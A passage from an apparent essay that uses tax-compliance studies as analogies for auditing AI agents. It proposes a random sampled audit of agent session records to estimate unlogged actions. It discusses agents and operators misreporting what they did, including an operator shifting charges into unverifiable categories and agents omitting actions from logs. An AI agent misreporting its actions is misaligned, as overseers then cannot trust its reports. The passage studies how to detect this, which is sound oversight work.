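| Firms that amended their returns | 19% | 14% |
| Amending firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 36% |
| Average revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, among firms that raised revenue | 36 cents | 93 cents |

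Most firms ignored the notices, perhaps because they could be prosecuted for doing so only if officials had delivered the notice in person. Firms that raised their revenue also raised their costs, by an average of 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue.

The sample notice from the later rounds lists reported revenue of $190,500 and outside revenue of $255,300, a discrepancy of $64,800. If a firm with this discrepancy followed the averages, it would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,400.

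The notices raised about $2 million in tax. They would have raised about $23 million if the firms that amended their returns had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else.

Some of the added costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that some firms had originally reported lower costs than their suppliers' records showed, perhaps to look smaller and attract less attention. But honest corrections don't explain the overall pattern well. Over a quarter of the notified firms had first reported no revenue, and firms most often added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are harder to verify than production costs. The authority would have needed full audits to determine which costs were false.

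Firms that knew the outside figure often copied it, although it left out most cash sales and so was only a minimum. Firms that didn't know the figure usually reported much less, which showed that they were still underreporting. This comparison between rounds suggests that an overseer of agents who finds an unlogged $200 payment should ask the operator for a complete corrected log before revealing which payment is missing. If the corrected log still omits the payment, it probably omits others.

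### When misreporting moves

The tax studies suggest that outside records improve reporting where they exist, and the evidence for this from Denmark and Chile is good. The studies also suggest, with good evidence from Ecuador, that such records may move some misreporting to places they don't cover. Carrillo and colleagues cite research that found a similar shift in Philippine customs, where a crackdown on one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

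Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent for a client and bills the client $12,000 for supplies and $1,000 for supplier research. The supplies actually cost $10,000. When the client starts checking card records, the company lowers the supply charge to $10,000 but raises the research charge to $3,000. The supply charge now matches the card records, but the client still pays $13,000. Nobody outside the company has a record of how much research the agent did.

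A client could catch this by watching the whole bill, especially whether unverifiable charges rise when verifiable ones fall. It could also pay a flat fee for research or refuse charges that lack outside evidence. Carrillo and colleagues similarly suggest that governments might limit tax deductions to costs that are easy to verify. But requiring outside evidence could encourage the company's agent to buy a $500 market report that comes with a receipt when it could have done equally good research itself for less.

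These lessons apply better to operators than to agents. An operator can lose customers or pay a fine, which gives it a motive to move misreporting elsewhere, and it has the means because it chooses the harness, the sellers and the form of the log. An agent's false report may be a mistake. A model that misreads an error message as a successful order isn't weighing the benefit of lying against the chance of an audit, so a threatening letter wouldn't necessarily reduce such errors.

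Outside records could still affect agents through the people who build them. If developers use order histories to find and correct false reports about purchases, the agent may improve at reporting purchases but not at reporting its internal research. Most of the remaining errors would then be in reports about research, even though the agent had not started misreporting research more often. The data could resemble the Danish data, with low misreporting where outside records exist and high misreporting elsewhere, but for a different reason. None of the three tax studies tested AI agents, so their percentages shouldn't be used to predict how often agents misreport.

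### A sampled audit of agents

An overseer could estimate agents' misreporting more directly with the equivalent of a random tax audit. The agent would have to work in an environment that fully records its activity, similar to the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept for coding agents. Someone other than the operator would need to control the recorder. The audit could work as follows:

1. Before the month begins, the overseer decides which actions count.
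2. The environment records every session, so neither the agent nor the operator can tell which ones the overseer will examine.
3. At the end of the month, the operator hands over its final log.
4. Only then does the overseer choose sessions at random.
5. Two reviewers separately read the full record of each chosen session and list the actions that count, without seeing the agent log.
6. The overseer looks for each action in the log and in the outside records.

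Suppose the agent with 1,300 actions worked in 2,000 sessions, and the overseer has two reviewers examine 200 of those sessions. The first finds 28 actions that are in neither the log nor the outside records, and the second finds 24. Both found 21 of the same actions, so together they found 31. Dual-system estimation is more useful here because the reviewers work separately, and the record they use contains most of what they are looking for. It gives a total of 28 × 24 / 21 = 32 actions in these sessions, which suggests that the reviewers missed one. The estimate could be too low, because both reviewers may overlook the same subtle actions.

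Each sampled session represents ten, so the overseer multiplies the results by ten:

| | Actions in the sample | Estimate for the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In both records | 72 | 720 |
| Only in the log | 18 | 180 |
| Only in the outside records | 8 | 80 |
| In neither record | 32 | 320 |
| Total | 130 | 1,300 |

These invented results match the true numbers exactly, but results from a real sample would vary. If the actions in neither record were spread thinly across the sessions, the 95% margin of error for the estimate of 320 would be about 105. The bottom of that range, 215, is still far above the 20 estimated from the two records alone. The margin would be wider if the actions were concentrated in a few sessions.

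A sample can easily miss a rare but expensive problem. If the agent hid a single $9,000 deal, examining a tenth of the sessions would have only a 10% chance of including it. The overseer could instead examine all 40 sessions in which the agent had authority to spend over $1,000, plus 160 of the other 1,960. Each of those 160 would then represent 12.25 sessions. In general, if a sampled session *i* contains *y*ᵢ hidden actions and had a probability *π*ᵢ of being selected, the estimated total is:

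Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

Two reviewers who each spend half an hour on a session would need 200 hours for the whole sample. That is far too much review for one office agent, but an insurer or a developer could spread the cost across many operators that use the same agent and harness. Sampling would also avoid asking every counterparty to report every action, which is what makes two-sided trade reporting expensive. To limit harm to privacy, the recorder could delete the unsampled sessions soon after the draw.

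The audit covers only what happens in the recorded environment. An operator could run a second agent on another computer, and a model might reject a supplier without recording it. Operators that agree to an audit may also be more honest than those that refuse.

The results may also go out of date quickly. The IRS applied its 2014–2016 misreporting rates to income earned in 2022, but an operator may change its agent's model several times a year. A new model could make fewer mistakes, or different ones, so the overseer would need a new sample after each major change.
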